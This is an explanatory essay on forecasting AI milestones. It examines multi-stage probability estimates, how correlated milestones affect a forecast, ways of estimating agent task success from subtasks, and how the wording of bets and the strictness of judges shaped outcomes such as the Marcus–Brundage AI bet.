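| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.1% for 2043, and the five derailment steps multiply to 38%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether their method was a trick, since a product of ten uncertain factors is almost bound to be small. They offered the 2100 column as a check, which shows that the method can produce a high number but not that the inputs for 2043 are right.

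The chain rule allows the probabilities of correlated steps to be multiplied, provided each is conditional on the earlier steps. Several readers objected to the multiplication because the steps are correlated, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this. They wrote that their 46% for chip and power production would be substantially lower if they were not already assuming AGI that is cheap to run. They also gave regulation and war higher probabilities than they otherwise would have, because they expected governments and rival powers to react to AGI.

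A narrower objection, that they had not adjusted far enough, is stronger. Their 70% chance that war won't delay AGI past the deadline comes from a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would cause that delay. Most of the 40% reflects the risk that China will invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But the step above assumes that chip production has grown enormously, and one reader pointed out that Taiwan would then probably matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that they may have been too attached to the current distribution of factories. Still, raising the 70% to 90% would only move the total from 0.4% to 0.5%.

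The same reader questioned the order of the steps. If the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. Sanders replied that the derailments come earlier, with the technical steps giving the chance of success if nothing disrupts progress and the rest giving the chance that nothing does. That order is coherent, but some of the derailment estimates rely on AGI already existing, as in the essay's example of Russia lashing out after the United States invents it. If AGI arrives late, there are few years in which that could happen, so the criticism still applies to those estimates. Even so, removing all five derailments would raise the forecast only to 1.1%.

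Leaving out events that speed AI up matters much more. The table includes wars and depressions but not a race between governments, an investment boom or breakthroughs by an early, expensive AGI. The reader gave each of these a 5% chance of putting the world back on course for 2043, which raises the total to about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers. The 5% figures are only illustrative, and the essay argues at length that early AI is unlikely to cause a sudden acceleration. But adding even a few percent for omitted routes would make the total several times the original 0.4% forecast.

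The technical steps also overlap. Better algorithms need less computing power, so progress on "we have the algorithms" is also progress on "they are cheap enough to run". The same advance might also bring faster learning and better robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers who think some steps succeed or fail together should keep the estimate for the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing that for all five technical steps leaves 16%, and multiplying by the 38% for avoiding derailment gives 6%. A forecast below 10% is therefore easier to defend than one below 1%.

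More recent expert opinion is far from either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if they did, it would be by 2039. Together, these imply very roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The survey's definition is easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work and doesn't require large-scale deployment. But removing robots and chip production from the 2043 table raises the result only to 1.4%, so the difference in definitions explains little of the gap.

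### How people judge compound events

Psychologists have found that people who judge a compound event as a whole make the opposite mistake. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Most people preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red, although its chance was only 48%. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance.

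People thus overrated the chance that a series of likely events would all occur and underrated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would. A forecaster with the same tendencies would set the chance of reaching every milestone on a list too high, and the chance of reaching at least one too low. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects the first error, which is a good reason to do it. But the marble draws were independent and had known chances. AI milestones share a common factor, so the chance of reaching all of them may be well above the product of their separate probabilities.

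The conjunction fallacy is a more extreme version of the same overestimate. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains that people sometimes judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's famous example, most people thought that Linda, a woman with a history of political activism, was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Adding details that fit together makes a story more convincing but less probable. A vivid account of how AI will learn to do eight tasks by 2027 could raise a forecast in the same way. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who know about the conjunction fallacy may find staged arguments more persuasive, presumably because a low final probability seems to correct for it.

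Splitting an event into alternative ways it could happen tends to raise its estimated probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler built this into their support theory in 1994. In one of their studies, people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Spelling out the possibilities brings to mind cases that people would otherwise overlook or discount.

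How this unpacking affects an AI forecast depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into parts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list five kinds of derailment and estimate a 62% chance that at least one will prevent AGI by 2043. Someone who estimated the chance of "any serious disruption" in one step might well give a lower figure, though we can't tell from support theory which figure would be more accurate. In an appendix, they list 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and note that this could suggest a starting guess of 9% for transformative AGI. They acknowledge that listing two futures without it and 20 with it would suggest 91%.

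### All tasks and all occupations

Surveys show that AI researchers' forecasts can differ greatly between two descriptions of nearly the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. One question was about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was about when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both were about feasibility, not about whether employers would actually replace anyone.

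An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in three surveys it was many decades later. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 122 years.

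| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about these jobs may have brought specific obstacles to mind, much as naming diseases brings deaths to mind. But the questions also differed in that only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

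The surveys are therefore weak evidence about decomposition itself, but strong evidence that experts' long-range forecasts are too unstable to take from a single question. Even for the same event, the forecast depended on the form of the answer. Researchers who gave the probability of "all tasks" by fixed years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who gave the year for fixed probabilities implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

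The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey can't show whether the gap persists, because its definition of AGI combines the two descriptions. That definition requires AI to outperform a strong professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Splitting an agent's task into subtasks

Most staged forecasts about AI won't resolve for years, but researchers can test the method on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task once in 400 attempts on average, 100 attempts will produce no successes 78% of the time. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed splitting such tasks into a fixed series of subtasks. The tester starts the agent at each subtask as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it succeeds, and multiplies the rates. Phuong's team called the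 subtasks milestones, but they are checkpoints within one task, not achievements to be reached by a date.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues compared this estimate with the success rate in complete runs. They ran each of ten logic, mathematics and programming tasks 100 times, and did the same for each subtask, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the tasks. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent answered every subtask correctly and in the right order, the measured success rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, and the method consistently underestimated success.

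The underestimate arose because agents could solve tasks in ways that the subtasks left out. One agent solved a problem in marathons per hour when the checkpoint expected kilometres per hour. In another task, an agent that had failed a subtask still had a one-in-twelve chance of guessing its answer and continuing. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend on one another, so the error is probably larger for open-ended work. For example, there may be no natural order in which to fix several bugs in a large program.

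For the one task that went wrong under the strict rule, the estimate depended heavily on the starting point. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first subtask, and their solutions were poor, so agents that continued from them did badly. When the researchers started the next subtask from a human-written solution instead, the overall estimate rose to 4.3%, although the agent actually succeeded about 1% of the time. The chance of a later step depends on how the earlier ones succeeded, so starting from a clean, prepared solution can mislead a forecaster, just as imagining the earlier steps wrongly can.

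*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises the same concern about a result from Phuong and colleagues. Two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four subtasks, and the reported upper limit on their chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. By the same kind of calculation, ten failures at a single subtask give an upper limit of 28%. The limit for the whole task is lower because it comes from multiplying four uncertain rates. That limit holds only if the agent has to pass all four subtasks and the prepared starting points resemble the ones it would reach by itself.

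### When splitting helps

Højmark and colleagues' results under the strict rule also support decomposition. When a task required every subtask in order, multiplying the subtasks' success rates gave about the right answer, with less noise. In their simulation of a task with two subtasks, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, the multiplied estimate had 9.5 times lower variance than an estimate from complete runs that used roughly the same amount of computing. They considered the method well suited to one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, in which an agent downloads Bitcoin software, creates a wallet and generates an address, because it is hard to see how an agent could do these in any other order.

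*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the same approach for a much longer chain, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The correct move is known at every point, so the researchers could test a model on a random sample of moves, estimate its success rate per move, and use that to predict the cost and the chance of success before running the full task. The estimate has to be precise for a chain this long, because an error rate of one in a million gives a 37% chance of completing a million moves without error, while one in ten million gives 90%. The method worked partly because the error rate per move stayed stable as the researchers added disks.

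Kaufman notes that companies often multiply the rates at which people pass each stage of a sale to estimate what share of those who see an offer will buy. He says, without giving data, that these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. Companies can at least observe thousands of customers at each stage, including how those who passed earlier stages behave at later ones.

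Forecasters of AI milestones can't sample the end of 2027 in this way, but they can use a scenario mixture, which splits the forecast by the pace of progress rather than into a chain of steps. With three scenarios and ten milestones, the forecaster makes thirty simple judgements, none of which requires imagining that nine other milestones have already been reached.

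## How wording and judging affect the count

Two forecasters can agree on what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027 and still disagree about how many milestones it will have reached, if they read the rules differently. According to *Mantic Monday*, prediction-market bettors have a slang word for someone who predicts events correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. One reading of a rule may affect every milestone on a list, so the rules are a source of correlation between milestones, separate from the correlation between capabilities.

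### One system or several

Some lists count a milestone if any AI system reaches it, while others require one system to do everything. Suppose two companies each have a system, each system has a 70% chance of reaching each of ten milestones, and all the outcomes are independent. The chance of reaching at least eight is then:

- 38% if the rules name one of the two systems in advance
- 62% if either system can win, but only by reaching eight itself
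- 95% if the successes of both systems count towards one total.

Rival systems tend to share weaknesses, so the real differences are smaller. Requiring a single system to reach all the milestones also makes them more dependent on each other, because a flaw in that system can hold back several milestones and no other system can make up for it.

The bet between Marcus and Brundage falls between these cases. It rules out ten completely separate systems but sets no maximum number. Marcus and Brundage let the judges decide how general the successful systems are.

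### An all-of-four question with two awkward items

Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI strictly requires a single system, unified enough to, for example, explain its answers to exam questions or describe what it is doing in a game. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the four criteria, which are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, about which models had met the criteria.

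| Criterion | Model said to have met it | Model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 | 2025 |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test everyday knowledge through ambiguous sentences | GPT-3 | 2020 |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | None | – |

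This is a second-hand summary, and some of it looks generous. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and lower on a harder version. The question also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web. Finally, the table includes results from three different models, but the question requires a single model.

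The game is awkward because practice is limited to 100 hours. In 2018, an OpenAI system designed for exploration sometimes found all 24 rooms, but only after far more play than that. Companies have little commercial reason to test whether their latest general models can do better at a 1984 game.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who try to expose the machine. But nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more, and its last contest, in 2019, had a very different format, so someone has to decide which modern test is equivalent. Mollick's post treats GPT-4.5's result as good enough, but a stricter reader could disagree.

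A forecast that every milestone on a list will be reached can depend almost entirely on one awkward item. If three criteria each have a 97% chance of being met by some date and the fourth has a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all four is 46% if they are independent, and between 41% and 50% however they are related. A forecaster should therefore spend most of their time on the fourth item, including on whether anyone will test it.

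The question remained open in mid-2026. A Metaculus listing from about that time shows a median date of 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. According to Mollick, AI had met three of the four criteria by 2025, so the last criterion and the requirement for a single system account for a delay of two years or more.

### Feasible or demonstrated

The Metaculus question is about when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", while the Marcus–Brundage bet is about what is technically feasible. Requiring a demonstration makes every milestone less likely to be met by the deadline. It also usually weakens the dependence between milestones, because each one is met only after someone takes an interest in it.

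The earlier formula for simulated arrival dates gives the size of this effect. If the common index and each milestone's required level both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the latent correlation is 0.5. At 15 index points a year, eight months is equivalent to 10 points. If the wait for a demonstration also varies separately for each milestone, with a standard deviation of eight months, the correlation falls to 100/300, or 0.33.

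A feasibility rule removes the wait but requires someone to judge what AI could do if people tried. Bettors already make such judgements when they concede early. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Besiroglu, at three to one, that AI would not autonomously write number theory papers of the quality published in the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030. Litt was also the judge. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026 because he expected AI to meet the condition very soon, although he said it had not yet done so. Anyone who dates milestones by concessions will therefore date some of them too early.

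Even a public demonstration can have two results. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A milestone of 80% would be reached only if the rules allowed the second harness.

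Scoring rules can also change after a question opens. The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* decided to use more generous rules because the data needed for the original ones were not public. If several milestones on a list used the same benchmark, a change like this would affect all of them.

### One model and five image prompts

A bet that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made in June 2022 shows how closely the technology and the rules can link items. He bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025, AI would be able to draw at least three of five scenes, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, or a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its beak. The model would get ten attempts at each scene, and the scene would count if at least one image was right in every detail.

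All five prompts test much the same ability, attaching each feature to the right object. Allowing ten attempts per prompt makes the results even more closely correlated. If each image has a 2% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the model has an 18% chance of passing each prompt and about a 5% chance of winning by passing at least three. If a single better model raises the chance per image to 20%, the chance of passing each prompt rises to 89% and the chance of winning to 99%.

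In September 2022, after three months, Alexander announced that he had won. He had judged three of the five scenes correct in images from Google's Imagen. Imagen's operators did not allow pictures of people, so he had replaced the human figures with robots. Readers disputed the substitution and some of the details, and he withdrew the claim. All five prompts included a person, so a ruling against robots would have disqualified every image.

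He claimed victory again in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes, two more than he needed. This claim was much stronger, also because he no longer needed robots. Readers still argued about details in a new picture he made to celebrate, such as whether a raven was on a fox's shoulder or on a strange bump beside it, and whether a basketball was red or orange in reddish light. If only three scenes had been correct, the bet could have depended on an argument like that.

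### "Approximately zero"

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus wrote that of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, "the number AI has solved still looks to be approximately zero". He mentioned that machines still make things up, and that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy books. *2025 in AI predictions* records Brundage's 2025 forecast that AI would "very roughly" be clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, but that forecast does not score the ten tasks.

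The best evidence against "approximately zero" came after Marcus's post. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. They also formalised the proof, writing it in a language that software can check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematics library verified the proof.

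This bears on two of the ten tasks, the conversion of proofs and the scientific discoveries. The Riemann proof is about 250,000 pages long by Marcus's account, so the amount of formal work is no longer an obvious barrier. But Alpöge and Claude were formalising their own argument, while the bet's 20 papers are by other people and from different areas of mathematics. If AI had a 97% chance with each paper and the outcomes were independent, it would convert all 20 only 54% of the time. At 99%, it would do so 82% of the time. Lean reports when a proof fails, so the AI can try again. However, Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, so a person may still need to.

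The discoveries are hard to judge because the bet allows little or no human involvement. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that it needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He also argued that it depended on Lean and a huge specialised library, which have no equivalent in fields like medicine.

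Other results from the same weeks raise the same issue. The list in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) includes a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity and a proposed new definition of the Standard Model of particle physics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports two proofs of the "VP versus VNP" conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The physics is closer to what Nobel committees reward but less settled, because a proof checker can't show that a theory describes nature. VentureBeat also reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

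The evidence on software is mixed. Redwood Research reported that AI can often complete enormous programming tasks if the results are easy to verify, and the bet requires only 10,000 lines. But the code must be free of bugs and can't just combine existing libraries. Claude Opus 5.5's low success rate on *Multi-step SWE* raises doubts about reliability, although the bet uses a different test.

The evidence on learning new video games has also changed quickly. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little sign that models improved by repeatedly playing a complex game called *Earthborne Rangers*. Two months later, Astra got its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% score seems more relevant to the bet than the 62.7%, because the bet permits some tailoring. But the puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games, so doing well on them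 does not establish that AI can learn "almost any" new game in a few hours.

The case is weaker for most of the remaining tasks. An outside reviewer thought AI could perhaps pass the novel-reading task at the end of 2025, and Google's Gemini answers viewers' questions about YouTube videos, which is part of what the film task requires. An AI that writes well would still fail the biography and legal brief tasks if it occasionally invented a fact or a case. The books and screenplays are the hardest to assess because the only creative-writing benchmark in Epoch's index uses short stories.

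### Capability or standard

Part of the disagreement is about what AI can do, which further tests could settle. The rest is about what the bet's wording requires, and would remain even if everyone had seen the same results.

| Task | Tests could show | Judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Films | Whether AI follows a new film and its jokes | How complete its understanding must be |
| Novels | How often its answers are wrong | How many errors "reliably" allows |
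| Biographies | How often it invents facts | Which inventions are "obvious" |
| Video games | How fast it learns unfamiliar games | How many failures "almost any" allows |
| Legal briefs | How often it invents cases | What makes a brief persuasive |
| Code | How many bugs reviewers find | How hard reviewers must look |
| Books and screenplays | Whether experts prefer them to human work | What counts as prize calibre without a prize |
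| Discoveries | Whether AI can succeed without expert guidance | Whether mathematics counts, and how much help is "little" |
| Proofs | Whether it converts all 20 papers | Which papers are fair, and how much background reading they may require |

The disagreement over Marcus's view of the Riemann proof is partly about capability and partly about definition. He believes that current AI could not have found the proof alone, which someone could refute by having AI prove something comparable without guidance. Whether Alpöge gave more than "little" guidance depends on how "little" is defined. Marcus and Alpöge agree that the guidance was important, so more facts about the collaboration might not settle that question.

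Claims about general intelligence have the same problem. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Marcus's "approximately zero" came within days of their statements, so much of the disagreement must come from the standards the three apply.

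Institutions with much more formal rules have run into similar trouble. More than 25 years ago, the Clay Mathematics Institute promised $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is now struggling to decide whether to pay a mathematician who worked with AI, according to an article in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, *Who will get the prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician or the AI?* (Weisberg, 2026). The institute's president said its rules predate the age of AI.

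### What the bet leaves to its judges

The feasibility clause helps Brundage because its guideline is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task, far more than an ordinary user could spend. A system that writes a hundred drafts, checks every claim and discards the bad drafts could therefore count, even if a chatbot's first draft would fail.

Even with the clause, the judges still need evidence. The terms don't require anyone to spend the $1 million, so the judges may have to infer what such an effort would produce. That is fairly easy for proofs, where similar work exists and software can check most of it. It is harder for a Pulitzer-calibre novel, because they would have to judge the quality of a book that nobody has written.

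The cost limit can also conflict with the rule on human involvement. The rules seem to allow ten person-weeks of engineering to adapt a system to scientific research, but they may not allow a leading scientist to spend the same amount of time steering the system towards a discovery. Alpöge's timeline of advances covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November 2026, so a panel could accept the effort as modest and still reject the result because he had guided it.

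Marcus and Brundage gave the judges, whom they choose by mutual agreement, broad discretion to settle such points. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. This protects both men from absurd technicalities. It also means one panel will decide what "reliably", "engaging", "cogent" and "calibre" mean across the whole list.

When one panel judges every task, its strictness is a common factor, just like the pace of AI progress. Suppose a lenient panel would pass each of ten tasks with a 90% chance, a strict one with a 50% chance, and both kinds are equally likely. Each task then has a 70% chance overall. If a different panel judged each task, the outcomes would be independent and the chance of at least eight passes would be 38%. With one panel for all ten, that chance is 49%, the average of 93% for a lenient panel and 5.5% for a strict one. Any two outcomes then have a correlation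 of 0.19, even though nothing about the technology links them.

A shared panel can also lower the chance of success. If a lenient panel would pass each task 98% of the time and a strict one 82%, and the two are equally likely, the average pass rate is 90%. The chance of at least eight passes would then be 93% with a separate panel for each task, but 87% with a single panel for all of them. Brundage's side of the bet would be favourable with separate panels and unfavourable with a single one.

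The judges' strictness matters a great deal for the screenplays and much less for the proofs, where they mainly have to check whether the count reaches 20. A forecaster using a factor model can treat strictness as a second factor with large weights on the vaguely worded tasks. A panel of judges with different standards should vary less in strictness than a single judge, because their differences would partly offset one another. But the judges would still hear the same arguments about what the words mean, and a precedent they set for one task could carry over to the next. For example, if they accept a rare invented fact in a biography, it becomes harder to insist on perfection in answers about a novel.

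## A worked forecast of eight tasks out of ten

Seven of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage seem more attainable than the rest: following films, understanding novels, writing biographies, learning video games, drafting legal briefs, producing bug-free code and converting proofs. The other three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even if AI does all of the first seven, it needs at least one of these three to reach the threshold of eight.

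The probabilities in this example are illustrative rather than measured, and readers can substitute their own. The forecaster considers three scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2027 and treats the tasks as independent within each scenario.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of each of the seven | Chance of each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 60% | 5% |
| Middle | 50% | 85% | 25% |
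| Fast | 25% | 98% | 60% |

The component probability of each of the seven tasks is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.82. For each of the other three tasks, it is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.2875. The expected count is therefore 7 × 0.82 + 3 × 0.2875 = 6.6.

Giving all seven tasks the same chance is a simplification, but it has little effect on the forecast. In the middle scenario, if the video games had a 55% chance and the other six tasks 90%, the average would still be 85%, and the chance of reaching eight would fall only from 25% to 24%.

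### Adding up the ways to reach eight

AI can reach at least eight by doing all seven easier tasks and at least one hard one, exactly six and at least two, or exactly five and all three:

P(at least 8) = P(7 of 7) × P(at least 1 of 3) + P(6 of 7) × P(at least 2 of 3) + P(5 of 7) × P(3 of 3).

If all ten tasks are independent, the first term is 0.82⁷ × (1 − 0.7125³) = 0.249 × 0.638, or about 16%. The table gives every term under independence and within each scenario.

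| Easier tasks + hard tasks | Independent | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + at least 1 | 16% | 0.4% | 19% | 81% |
| 6 + at least 2 | 8% | 0.1% | 6% | 8% |
| 5 + 3 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| At least eight | 24% | 0.5% | 25% | 89% |

Weighting the three scenarios gives 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.50 × 25% + 0.25 × 89% = 35%. The component probabilities are the same as under independence, so the extra 11 percentage points come entirely from dependence. The fast scenario contributes nearly two thirds of the 35%, although it has only a one-in-four chance of occurring.

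The full count distribution is also wider at the bottom.

| Tasks reached | Independent | Three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 14% | 12% |
| 6 | 27% | 17% |
| 7 | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | 18% | 17% |
| 9 | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5% |

### When AI reaches one of the hard tasks

Suppose the judges rule that AI has made a Nobel-calibre discovery and have not yet ruled on any other task. If the tasks are independent, this ruling doesn't change the chances of the other nine. The chance of at least eight successes still rises from 24% to 46%, because the discovery counts as one of the eight and the seven easier tasks could supply the rest.

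In the scenario model, the ruling is also evidence about the pace of progress. The forecaster multiplies each scenario's weight by the chance of the discovery in that scenario, which gives 0.0125, 0.125 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.2875, gives new weights of 4% for slow, 43% for middle and 52% for fast. The chance of success rises from 29% to 42% for the books and for the screenplays, and from 82% to 91% for each easier task. The chance of at least eight successes rises to 73%.

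The forecast depends on how the forecaster learned of the success. If someone checks all three hard tasks and reports only that AI reached at least one, the chance of reaching eight is 63%, not 73%. AI reaches at least one of the three 58% of the time even in the middle scenario, so this report is weaker evidence for the fast scenario.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that earlier results might have come from AI solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. But for decades beforehand, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

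Forecasters had not expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, the Metaculus forecast was around 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz notes that many participants don't keep their numbers up to date. A market on whether someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 then rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

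Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. In the one-factor Gaussian model, if the Riemann proof had a 1% chance beforehand, a rise from 5% to 50% would need a latent correlation of about 0.6. That is high but conceivable for two problems in mathematics, and much harder to defend for a proof and a screenplay. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which he regards as an amazing feat that generalised to little else. A forecaster who agrees with him should raise the books and screenplays by less than the scenario model does, which gives a forecast between 46% and 73%.

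The Riemann proof is evidence about the pace of progress even if the judges never count it as a discovery made with little human involvement. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code. Suppose a forecaster who chose the original weights before November thinks such a proof was twice as likely in the fast scenario as in the middle one, and twice as likely in the middle one as in the slow one. The weights become 11%, 44% and 44%, and the chance that AI passes at least eight tasks rises from 35% to 51%, even though it has not officially passed any yet.

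### Not yet is not the same as no

AI can pass a task at any time before the deadline, but a task counts as failed only once the deadline arrives. In early December 2026 almost thirteen months remain, so AI may still pass the tasks it hasn't yet done.

Suppose that any task AI will reach by the deadline has a 40% chance of having been reached already. In the fast scenario, each discovery has a 60% chance of being made by the deadline, so the chance that it is still missing today is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%. In the slow scenario, that chance is 98%. Because the two figures are close, a missing discovery is only weak evidence about which scenario is true. A settled failure has a 40% chance in the fast scenario and a 95% chance in the slow one, so it is much stronger evidence.

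| News about the discoveries | Slow | Middle | Fast | At least eight | If tasks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 25% | 35% | 24% |
| Reached | 4% | 43% | 52% | 73% | 46% |
| Not reached yet | 28% | 51% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Settled failure | 33% | 53% | 14% | 20% | 15% |

The gap is wider for all three hard tasks together. Brundage would have lost if AI had failed at all of them, but he still has a 21% chance under the same assumptions if AI just hasn't reached any of them yet. The 40% is a guess, and it should rise as the deadline approaches, because by the last week of 2027 a task that AI hasn't reached yet will hurt his chances almost as much as one it has failed.

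### Changing the inputs

The table shows how the 35% responds to different assumptions, changing one thing at a time except in the last row.

| Assumption | Each of the seven | Each of the three | At least eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 82% | 29% | 35% |
| The three have chances of 10%, 50% and 90% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| The middle scenario is split in two | 82% | 29% | 40% |
| Ten points of weight move from slow to fast | 86% | 34% | 44% |
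| The panel rejects half the successes on the three | 82% | 14% | 21% |
| It also rejects a tenth of the successes on the seven | 74% | 14% | 12% |

Splitting the middle scenario into a slower and a faster half widens the spread of possible paces. In the slower half, each of the seven tasks has a 75% chance and each of the three has a 10% chance; in the faster half, the chances are 95% and 40%. The averages are still 85% and 25%, but the chance of reaching eight in the middle scenario rises from 25% to 34%. The original 35% is therefore probably a little low for these component probabilities.

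The weights matter more, because each percentage point moved from the slow scenario to the fast one adds about 0.9 points to the answer. Past forecasts give some reason to shift weight in that direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it, while company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. But a forecaster who has already raised the fast scenario's weight to account for this record shouldn't do so again.

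The strictness of the panel matters most. In the last two rows, AI is as capable as in the first, but the judges accept less of what it does. Rejecting half of the successes on the hard tasks lowers the forecast to 21%. Also rejecting one in ten of the successes on the easier tasks nearly halves that, because Brundage can have only two failures in total, and both will probably be on the hard tasks.

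Such a panel is easy to imagine, because Marcus still counted approximately zero of the tasks as solved in September 2026. On the discoveries, strict judges could object that a result is too minor or that an expert helped too much. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old school student who used AI on her laptop to solve problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. No expert had to lead that work, but the problems are far from Nobel calibre. The Riemann proof is a much greater result, but a leading mathematician guided it.

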